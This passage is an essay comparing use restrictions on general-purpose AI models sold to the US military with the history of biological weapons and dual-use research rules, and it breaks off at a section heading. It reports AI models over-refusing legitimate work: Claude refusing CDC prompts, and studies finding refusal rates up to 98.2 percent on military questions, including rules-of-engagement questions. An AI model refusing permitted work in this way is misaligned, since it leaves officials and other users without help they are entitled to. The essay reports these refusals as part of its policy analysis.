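# Drawing lines between acceptable and prohibited military uses of general-purpose AI models

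## What a use restriction is and how a model reaches a military customer

A use restriction is a term in a usage policy, licence or contract that forbids a customer from using an AI model in certain ways. AI companies set such terms for armed forces because they sell general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are not built for any one use. The best-documented customer is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as deals for prototypes, with applications from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Which of these uses a supplier may forbid became a public dispute in early 2026, when Anthropic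 refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Governments have faced a similar problem in biology since 1969, because the same research can protect people against a disease or help someone turn it into a weapon. They have tried several ways to separate acceptable research from prohibited research, and the results are documented.

The request "list the vehicles in these images with their coordinates" could serve civilian or military purposes. A relief agency could send it after a flood to find stranded cars. An analyst could send it for an intelligence report on traffic at a foreign port. A targeting officer could send it, pick a truck from the answer and approve a strike. A program could send it and pass the coordinates to an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The text of the request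 and a correct answer would be the same in all four cases.

Civilian and military uses overlap even in the data. xView is a public collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects of 60 kinds, many of them vehicles. Staff of the Pentagon's innovation unit and of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military, helped build it. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, suggested using it for census mapping, economic reporting and disaster response. The sponsors wanted new tools for national security as well as disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) used the same images and grouped 46 of the 60 classes, including construction equipment and railway vehicles,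 as "mobile targets".

Finished systems can also have both military and humanitarian uses. Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts satellite, drone and other intelligence on one map. It can largely automate counting vehicles in an image, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response* reported that the military used Maven after the 2024 hurricane to help responders work out where to send aid. The NGA says its own Maven program helped with relief after Typhoon Halong in October 2025.

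In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used Maven to choose targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could have the system, which included Anthropic's model Claude, list targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates.

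On paper, a person approves each of those strikes. Klare says that officers "supposedly" review every target, and cites Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that approval could become a formality. Two figures lend her fear some support, though neither shows how long anyone looked at a given target. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an Army corps with Maven and roughly 20 people matched an Iraq war targeting cell that had used more than 2,000. People can gradually stop really reviewing the strikes they approve, even if nobody changes the software or the request.

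Technology like this is usually called dual use, meaning that it can serve both a beneficial or permitted end and a harmful or forbidden one. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) recounts that US policy first used the term more narrowly, for research with both civilian and military applications, with nuclear physics as the classic case. A 2004 report then extended the term to biology, for technologies that could serve human betterment or bioterrorism. The civilian-or-military definition is little help when the customer is an army, since much of what an army does is both military and lawful. Under the broader definition, almost all life-science research could count as dual use, so a US advisory board created a smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for the few experiments that raised serious issues. Claude is also dual use, but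 that doesn't help decide whether to allow the vehicle request.

### What a rule can attach to

The biological rules in the National Academies' survey apply to a purpose, an object, an activity or a user, and AI rules apply to the same four things. Examples appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company's account of its Pentagon contract, and in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

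| The rule attaches to | Biological example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows research on defences | OpenAI's contract forbids intentional domestic surveillance of US persons |
| Object | A 2012 US policy on research oversight covered 15 named agents and toxins | The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation shut Anthropic's products out of national security systems |
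| Activity | The same policy covered seven types of experiment, such as those that make an agent more transmissible | OpenAI's contract forbids independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| User | US law names "restricted persons" who may not possess certain agents | The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, need a new agreement before they can use OpenAI's services |

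Each of these rules has trouble with the vehicle request. A purpose rule comes closest to what most people would want, but the text of the request does not state its purpose, and whoever asked for the list may not be the person who uses it next month. An object rule is easy to check but very blunt, because removing Claude from a network blocks the flood map as well as the target list. An activity rule has to cover what somebody does with the answer, since finding vehicles is part of every case. A user rule that excludes the military would also have excluded the active-duty units and National Guard members who did relief work after Hurricane Helene.

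Rule-makers often combine them. The 2012 policy covered only experiments that involved a listed agent and belonged to one of the seven types. As the District Court describes it, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than its commercial one because of who the customer was. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still forbade two specific uses.

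### Routes to the customer

How much a supplier can do about a forbidden use depends partly on who runs the model. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between Pentagon workspaces.

The most direct route is the developer's own cloud service, where the developer runs the model and the customer sends prompts and receives answers. OpenAI describes its February 2026 agreement this way. The company runs its own classifiers, which are separate models that score or block prompts and answers that appear to break a rule. It also says it will not put models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on such a device, so a cloud-only contract rules the weapon out. That argument is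 fair for software that must steer a weapon without a connection, but it does not cover a list of coordinates that a model in the cloud writes and another program sends to the weapon.

Anthropic mostly reached the Pentagon through other companies. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks on Palantir's platform. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner platforms. Under this arrangement, Anthropic delivers a finished model and another organization operates it. According to the District Court, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or alter the model after delivery. The platform partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so its restrictions reach military officers through them.

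A model can reach a classified network from its developer or through a contractor, but the process is slow. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months of vetting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that fitting a model into classified systems takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud. The slow process left Maven dependent on Claude for its language-model functions. In 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to supply its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent reports that by September, Michael estimated that the move off Claude was about 90 percent complete. Unclassified work has a separate portal, GenAI.mil, which recently added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini for a workforce of 3 million, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers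 access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A military customer can also obtain a model without a supplier, because anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the developer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on a military model built on gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. Small models suit this route. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on open models of around ten billion parameters because military users need fast answers and may have to run the model on local hardware. A licence can still prohibit some uses of a downloaded model, but the developer does not see how the model is used.

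Any of these routes allows three kinds of limits. Training can make a model refuse certain requests. Classifiers can check prompts and answers while the model runs and flag or block some of them. A contract can forbid a use that the model would carry out if asked.

These limits can differ. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI kept its public model's standard guardrails for GenAI.mil but accepted an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows. The contract therefore allowed requests that the model might refuse. Claude Gov had the opposite arrangement, in which only the contract imposed Anthropic's two bans.

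The Pentagon has also taken an interest in training. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

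### Two kinds of error

A restriction can fail by forbidding legitimate work or by permitting dangerous work. A filter that reads only the text of the vehicle request will either refuse the relief agency its map or also answer the program that feeds an autonomous weapon. Better filtering of the same text won't help, because the text doesn't contain the facts that distinguish the two cases.

In one example of the over-strict error, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. The District Court found that Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. On military questions, measured refusal rates vary widely. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* tested 31 public models and three military ones, with a main question set from veterans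 of the US Army and special forces, and found outright refusal rates as high as 98.2 percent. Johns and colleagues put 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models and found few refusals.

The questions probably explain much of that gap. Johns and colleagues supplied the answer options and screened their questions for violence beforehand. Also, 98.2 percent is the extreme of a range, not an average. Still, the few refusals tended to involve questions where an answer matters most, such as when troops may engage and how they must treat detainees. Terms like "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some refusals, even in questions about how to obey the rules.

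Refusal rates don't measure the over-permissive error, in which a model helps with a prohibited use. A quiz could hardly measure it either, since the harm lies in what somebody later does with a correct answer. The supplier is also less likely to learn of this error, because a commander who gets the coordinates for a forbidden use has no reason to report it, unlike an official whose prompt fails.

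Any restriction, in biology or in AI, can be judged by whether anyone can define the line and whether anyone can enforce it. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A laboratory can check its freezer against a list of 15 agents, but the list may omit the one that matters. Anthropic's two bans named the military uses it most wanted to prevent, but the company could not directly see whether the Pentagon complied.

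## Biological weapons rules from 1969 to 2007: purpose, lists and experiments of concern

President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare for the United States on November 25, 1969, and said that the country's biological programme would do only defensive research. The U.S. Department of State's published text and history of the 1972 treaty that followed gives immunization as an example of such research. A secret order issued the same day as Nixon's statement, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also allowed the programme to study the offensive side of an agent where this was necessary to develop a defence. A laboratory could therefore still study how an attack would work, and an outsider would have to know the purpose of the work before calling it a breach.

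Britain proposed an international ban on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, but dropped this demand in March 1971. By August, the Soviet Union and the United States had submitted identical drafts. The UN General Assembly commended the text by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to abolish a whole category of weapon, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It now has 189 member states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

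### The wording of Article I

In Article I, the core prohibition of the Biological Weapons Convention, each state promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same promise covers weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them.

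The phrase "never in any circumstances" in the Biological Weapons Convention bars states from keeping biological weapons even in response to another state's. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in a United Nations note on the treaty, interprets the phrase as giving up reciprocity. This was a change from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had banned only the use of such weapons in war, and which some states had joined while reserving a right to retaliate in kind.

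The final treaty bans development but not research. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1971 study of chemical and biological warfare, *The Prevention of CBW*, noted that the British draft had done the opposite, banning research aimed at making forbidden agents without mentioning development. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, suggests that the treaty left research out because civilian research is hard to separate from military research, and defensive military research from offensive. Goldblat also points out that the line between research and development is blurred in biology, since a country can develop a warfare agent inside a research laboratory. A government accused of development can therefore often answer that it was only doing research.

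The Convention does not define or list any agent. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to toxins made in a chemical factory as well as those from living organisms. Its wording is not limited to organisms known in 1972.

The phrase "types and in quantities" gives an outsider something to measure. Testing a vaccine could explain a few vials of anthrax bacteria, but not tonnes of them in a form suited to spraying. However, the parties never agreed how much of any agent each peaceful purpose requires, and Goldblat notes that they do not have to declare what they hold. Inspectors also cannot track quantities of a bacterium as they would plutonium, because a small sample can grow into a large stock. SIPRI had seen the difficulty with quantities in the British draft, which implied a limit but gave no number, even though defensive research required some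 production.

The permitted purposes are "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". According to Goldblat, the negotiators explained that "prophylactic" covers medical work such as diagnosis, treatment and immunization, and that "protective" covers masks, filters, detectors and decontamination equipment. A state may not keep agents for defence in the military sense, or for deterrence. Nobody clarified "other peaceful purposes", though Goldblat assumes that it includes scientific experiments.

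The second paragraph, which bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", has no such exemption. When Switzerland ratified the treaty, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items met that description, and the United States objected. In the US view, the ban applied to items whose design showed that they could have no other use, or that they were intended to be capable of the forbidden use. Goldblat comments that few items would meet those criteria. An American item arguably did a generation later.

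### Why the drafters chose purpose

Lawyers call the rule in the first paragraph the general purpose criterion, but "purpose test" is clearer here because the rule has nothing to do with general-purpose AI models. The World Health Organization's *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004) explains why the negotiators of this treaty and the later Chemical Weapons Convention adopted it. Banning phosgene, the main lethal gas of the First World War, would have cut off a raw material for plastics, and banning the growth of dangerous microbes in bulk would have threatened vaccine production. The same material could serve legitimate or prohibited purposes, as can a request to find vehicles in satellite images.

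The Soviet bloc's first draft banned chemical and biological "weapons" without defining them or mentioning agents. The United States asked whether a state could then stockpile unlimited nerve gas as long as it kept the gas out of shells. The draft's sponsors added a clause on specially designed equipment, but the draft still did not cover the agents themselves, a gap that the purpose test closed.

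SIPRI's researchers classed biological agents with nerve gas as "single purpose" products, which had no civilian use beyond militarily insignificant amounts for vaccines and laboratories, so they didn't consider biology the hard case. On that view, any large stock would prove a violation. The WHO's point about vaccine production weakens this view, and so does later technology. In 1997, Goldblat wrote that a small group of people might produce large quantities of toxic material quickly, in premises that would be hard to identify.

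Lists were still useful as guides for inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals for verification, but its ban can also apply to chemicals that are not listed. The WHO compared several lists of likely biological agents from defence agencies and other bodies and showed how much they could differ. A treaty based on any one of them would have left out agents that another government considered dangerous.

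### Who judges a state's purpose

In practice, each state judges its own purpose first. If another state disagrees, Article V provides for consultation. Article VI allows a state to complain to the UN Security Council and obliges every party to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", but few governments have the satellites and agents to collect it. Any of the Council's five permanent members can also veto an investigation, including one into itself.

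The drafters had considered stronger ways to investigate complaints. The original British proposal included a complaint and investigation mechanism, according to the US non-profit group NTI. Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament, includes a question to the government that November about whether it would try to restore automatic fact-finding by the UN Secretary-General after a complaint of biological attack. Goldblat recalls a suggestion during the talks that the Security Council's permanent members give up their veto over investigations, but the treaty includes neither this nor automatic fact-finding.

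No government used Article VI for almost fifty years, until Russia filed a complaint in October 2022 about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. In the Security Council, Russia and China voted for an investigation; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten members abstained. The resolution failed, and the vote did not establish whether the complaint was true.

In 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information each year on relevant laboratories, and they later added their biodefence programmes. These declarations are politically but not legally binding, and nobody checks them. The underlying difficulty, according to Goldblat, is that "hostile intentions, like any other intentions, cannot be verified." Intentions can't be observed directly, but courts routinely infer them from conduct. The Convention has nobody with the power to collect evidence of conduct.

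### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, became one of its three depositaries and declared that it had no prohibited agents or weapons. Around the same time, it was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that Soviet leaders created in 1973 and 1974. Its institutes did genuine work on vaccines and medicines, which gave them a reason to own fermenters, employ microbiologists and keep dangerous organisms. They used this work as cover for developing agents for the military.

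Civilian cover also weakened the quantity test. The WHO notes that past offensive programmes relied more on a "warm" production base, meaning plants kept ready to start, than on large stockpiles. A plant that makes a legal product in peacetime but could switch to making a weapon in wartime has no incriminating stockpile to find.

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. US officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised the matter with Moscow, which blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible during the 1980s. He later led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team published a map showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological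 weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted it and ordered it closed. NTI writes that the programme "supposedly" closed in 1992, and the caution is reasonable because Russia never let US and British inspectors into its military biological sites.

The purpose test worked here. Once the facts were known, nobody had to debate whether anthrax for missile warheads had a peaceful justification. A list of banned organisms would have worked no better, because a vaccine institute could have legitimately held most of them. The failure was in detection, since for more than a decade the best evidence came from an accident and a defector.

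Iraq shows what inspectors can do with real powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission to dismantle Iraq's prohibited weapons. Tuzmukhamedov stresses that it operated outside the Convention. Its inspectors learned that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and Iraq could not explain where it had gone. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. The inspectors succeeded by arguing from quantity, but this took four years of intrusive inspection in a defeated country that had accepted them as a condition of the ceasefire.

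### Three secret US projects

The Soviet programme was hidden, but the law clearly prohibited it. The law was less clear about the American projects, even after the facts came out. On September 4, 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that US agencies had been running secret biodefence projects close to the limits of the treaty.

Under Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had a contractor build and test a copy of a Soviet-designed germ bomblet, because the agency feared that such bomblets were for sale. The tests used harmless material, and the copy lacked parts that a working weapon would need. For Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small production plant in Nevada from equipment on the open market, to find out whether terrorists could do the same without anyone noticing. The plant made only a harmless substitute. Under Jefferson,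 which was still a plan, the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to reproduce an altered form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described and test whether the US vaccine protected against it.

Officials defended all three as protective. They argued that a country cannot design detectors for a bomblet without knowing how far the bomblet spreads its contents, and cannot trust a vaccine it has never tested against the agent it fears. The work involved tiny amounts of dangerous material or none. Nixon's 1969 order had allowed this kind of research.

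Critics replied that good motives could not excuse Clear Vision, because the second paragraph of Article I, which covers means of delivery such as bomblets, contains no exemption for protective work. They also asked how Washington would have reacted to the same three projects in Iraq or Iran. The United States had left the work out of its annual declarations, so other governments could not compare the stated purpose with the activity. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, argued that even without inspections, states could show good faith by being open and reading the prohibitions strictly.

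Jefferson seems the easiest of the three to defend under the treaty's text, since making a small sample to test a vaccine is close to a central example of a "prophylactic" purpose. Bacchus used ordinary commercial equipment and no dangerous agent, so it is hard to find a breach, although a secret germ factory is the kind of site an inspector would look for. Clear Vision is the hardest to defend, because by the standard the United States had applied to Switzerland, a copy of a germ bomblet has a design with no use except as a weapon. The best reply is that the copy was incomplete and never meant to be capable of an attack. This depends on trusting the people who built it, and no outside body ever ruled on the question.

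### The failure of the verification protocol

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had been trying for ten years to create a body to verify compliance. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures, and in 1994 a special conference opened negotiations on a legally binding agreement. By the spring of 2001, the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories, and created an international organization to visit some of these sites at random and investigate suspected violations.

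On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the draft and said no revision could save it. US negotiators argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, since a legitimate laboratory and a weapons laboratory can have the same equipment. They also said inspectors could expose biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information. Officials told the *New York Times* reporters that the wish to keep projects like Clear Vision secret had also been a significant reason for the decision. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The delegates suspended the meeting for a year.

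The American objection about detection had some merit. Iraq's programme was uncovered under inspectors with far greater powers than the protocol would have granted. But the case for the protocol did not depend on every visit finding a weapon. Declarations would have given inspectors a baseline, and a state that lied in one would have had to keep the lie consistent through later visits. It is impossible to know how much this would have deterred a future secret programme like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat.

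SIPRI had observed thirty years earlier that verification was often probably "a proxy issue" for political obstacles in superpower disarmament talks. The reported motive in 2001 fits that pattern, though the technical objection was also genuine. Dando and Whitby (2025), who helped try to strengthen the Convention in the 1990s, think rapid progress is unlikely in the present international situation.

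### Select agents: controlling access

Unlike the Convention, the United States had police and courts to enforce rules within its borders. It built an access control system, which restricts who may have a material and under what conditions.

The system began in 1996, after a man with ties to white supremacist groups tried to obtain plague bacteria from a commercial collection. Congress created a programme to control transfers of dangerous organisms, starting with a list of 42 pathogens and toxins, according to the National Academies. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died.

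The USA PATRIOT Act of that year made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a reasonable justification such as protection or genuine research. This brought the purpose test into criminal law, where prosecutors and juries judge the purpose. The act also barred "restricted persons", including fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions, from possessing the listed agents. Under a 2002 law, a laboratory that wants to work with the listed organisms and toxins, called "select agents", must register, submit its staff for background checks and report any theft, loss or release.

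Inspectors can easily check most of this against records, without judging anyone's motives. The system is weak against people with authorised access. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 letters. Ivins died before prosecutors could bring charges, and a National Academies committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the bureau was right, the attacker would have qualified for access under almost any rule.

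Select agent rules also apply to physical material. The National Academies point out that neither law set requirements for publishing research results, although the programme does require review of certain experiments. A researcher could therefore publish methods for making a listed organism more dangerous, even though the rules restricted transfers of the organism itself.

### From mousepox to experiments of concern

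Earlier in 2001, a paper from a team in Canberra had given governments a reason to worry about what scientists publish. The team was trying to make a contraceptive that would spread among mice, a serious farm pest in Australia. The mousepox virus they altered for this purpose killed mice that should have resisted it, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not make people ill, but the paper raised the possibility that a similar change could help a human poxvirus overcome a vaccine.

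None of the existing rules addressed the danger of the mousepox work, which was what a reader might learn from it. The work had a peaceful purpose, so it was legal under the Convention. Mousepox was not a US select agent, and the laboratory was not in the United States.

The US National Research Council responded with a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Fink report, published in 2004 as *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, tried a rule based on activity. It named seven kinds of experiment that informed scientists should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them in full. These were experiments that would:

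- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless organism harmful;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of hosts it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The mousepox work would have belonged on this list, at least in hindsight, but so would a good deal of useful medical research. For example, a laboratory may need to study how bacteria become resistant to a drug in order to keep the drug working. The committee wanted such work reviewed rather than banned, and preferred to leave most of the judgement to scientists and their institutions. It also warned that American oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted something similar, as was already clear from the mousepox paper,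 which came from Australia.

In 2005, the federal government followed one of the report's main recommendations and set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board created the category of dual-use research of concern, which it defined in 2007 as work that could be "reasonably anticipated", "based on current understanding", to yield information, materials or methods open to being "directly misapplied by others". The misuse had to threaten public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies).

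"Reasonably anticipated" was meant to exclude far-fetched misuse. Almost any finding about a pathogen could contribute to a weapon after enough later discoveries, and a reviewer with relevant expertise was not expected to consider every such possibility. "Based on current understanding" protects researchers from blame for dangers that nobody could have foreseen when they made the assessment. "Directly misapplied" excludes work that would need substantial further research before it could do harm. Basic studies of how a virus enters a cell would normally fall outside the definition, even if a weapons scientist might one day find them useful.

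The words "by others" mark the biggest change from the purpose test. Under the Convention, whether an agent is legal depends on the intentions of whoever holds it. Under the 2007 definition, a scientist with good intentions can still produce research of concern, because someone else who reads the paper could misuse it. Anyone applying this definition therefore has to predict what unknown people could do with a result that may not exist yet, rather than judge the researcher's intentions.

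The mousepox experiment shows that reviewers could interpret this wording differently. The result surprised the team, but two other Australian virologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in 2001 that earlier research had made it predictable. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether anyone should have "reasonably anticipated" it. They could also disagree about "directly", because someone who wanted to harm people would have had to make the same change in a different virus and find that it had the same effect.

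To account for surprises, the board advised that oversight run from the design of an experiment through to publication, so that a project could be classed as research of concern after it began. In 2007, laboratories had no federal duty to follow this advice. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the development of policy from the Fink report through the board's work to the federal policy of 2012, which attached conditions to government funding for research in this category.

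## Biological research rules from 2011 to 2026: repeated attempts at a definition

The first hard case for the 2007 definition of dual-use research of concern came in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Both teams wanted to find out whether it could naturally become able to spread easily between people.

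The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had paid for both projects. No rule yet required NIH or the universities to ask beforehand whether someone could misuse the results. The US advisory board first reviewed the work in the autumn of 2011, after the teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. By then the viruses existed and Fouchier had described the results at a conference, so the board could only advise on how much to publish.

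### The board's two answers on H5N1

In its first recommendation, which the government announced in December 2011, the board unanimously asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. Members thought that misuse of such a virus could do harm on an exceptional scale, and that few readers needed the details. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days so that others could debate them. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* says the researchers did not resume them until January 2013.

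The board had no power to order a redaction. The government had not classified the flu papers, and a 1985 presidential directive rules out restrictions on unclassified, federally funded research unless a statute provides otherwise. The National Academies describe the directive as the foundation of US policy on publishing research.

Redaction also required a way to get the missing details to people with a good use for them, such as health officials watching poultry for dangerous mutations. Philip Campbell of *Nature* later told the National Academies that this was impractical because someone would have to hold the data, set criteria for access and judge each request, and a university or public health laboratory would struggle to keep the details confidential. US export controls added a complication. They largely exempt openly published research, but authors who accept limits on distribution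 can lose the exemption and might then need a licence to send the withheld pages abroad.

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised manuscripts. It voted 18 to 0 in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The revisions made the work look less dangerous because Fouchier now explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Members had also heard more about how the mutations could guide surveillance. The minority still thought Fouchier's paper gave readers too much help, and board member Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, complained afterwards that the meeting's agenda had favoured publication. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

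The reversal came partly from new facts and partly from the lack of any workable option between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful. *Nature* adopted a general policy that year of not redacting key findings. Campbell said that six of the journal's papers from 2015 and 2016 had needed a technical assessment for dual-use concerns, and that it had rejected none of them because of risk.

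The review came late because nobody had both the duty and the authority to apply the definition before a manuscript existed. The definition was not to blame, since making a deadly flu more transmissible was close to a textbook case of research of concern.

### A list of agents and a list of experiments

On the day the board reconvened, the government issued its first policy requiring federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. A project's danger was assessed only if it combined a listed agent with a listed type of experiment. The 15 agents and toxins included anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus, smallpox virus and highly pathogenic bird flu. The seven types of experiment were defined by their possible effects. They largely followed the Fink report's list, but added making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating one of the 15 agents if it had been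 eradicated or gone extinct.

Reviewers then applied a definition close to the board's 2007 wording to decide whether the project was research of concern. If it was, the agency and the researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. The agency could also classify the work or end its funding, as Aftergood (2012) noted in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* when the policy came out.

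A companion policy of September 2014 made universities and other federally funded institutions responsible for part of the review. The scientist in charge of a project checked it first and referred any work with a listed agent to an institutional committee, which judged its likely effects. Review now began at the laboratory, before a paper reached a journal, in line with the main lesson of the H5N1 affair.

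The two lists made the early steps quick, and most biologists never had to go further. The lists also produced errors in both directions. Several speakers told the National Academies that some work with a listed agent and a listed effect was harmless, while experiments outside the lists could be dangerous. The 15 listed agents included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a guidance page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), acknowledges that research outside the lists may also be of concern. Institutions could choose to review such research, but without federal oversight.

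The process also depended on scientists recognising that their own work could be dangerous. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, told the National Academies that few faculty members in a highly regarded department knew much about the advisory board or the policy. Many colleagues assumed that the rules were for people working on obviously alarming problems, but the mousepox team had not thought its own work was alarming.

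### Horsepox

In January 2018, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a virus that had probably died out in nature, from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Tonix, a US drug company, paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which the world eradicated by 1980 and now officially exists in only two laboratories. Critics feared that the paper would help someone rebuild smallpox.

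The US policies of 2012 and 2014 would have treated the two cases very differently:

| Question | H5N1 experiments | Horsepox synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent one of the 15? | Yes, as highly pathogenic bird flu | No |
| Could the work have one of the seven effects? | Yes, it made the virus more transmissible | No, because recreating an extinct virus counted only if the virus was on the list |
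| Could others directly misapply the result to cause serious harm? | Probably, though the advisory board split over Fouchier's paper | A reviewer would not have reached this question |
| Did the policies apply to the laboratory? | Yes, because NIH paid for both projects | No, because a private company paid a Canadian university |

A reviewer who had considered misuse would have found the question hard to settle. Evans argued that the synthesis only confirmed what had been clear since 2002, when other scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. On that view, the paper added little to what a capable attacker already knew. Critics answered that poxviruses are far larger and harder to build than poliovirus, so the published success removed real doubt about whether one could be made. They also questioned the benefit of the work, since safer smallpox vaccines already existed.

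The rules did not cover the horsepox research for two reasons. The definition relied on a list of dangerous agents, but horsepox is a harmless relative of one, and the danger lay in what people could learn from working with it. The research also fell outside the rules' jurisdiction, so even a perfect definition would not have covered it. The journal's committee on dual-use research reviewed the paper and cleared it, so the check again came at publication, after the work was complete.

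### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

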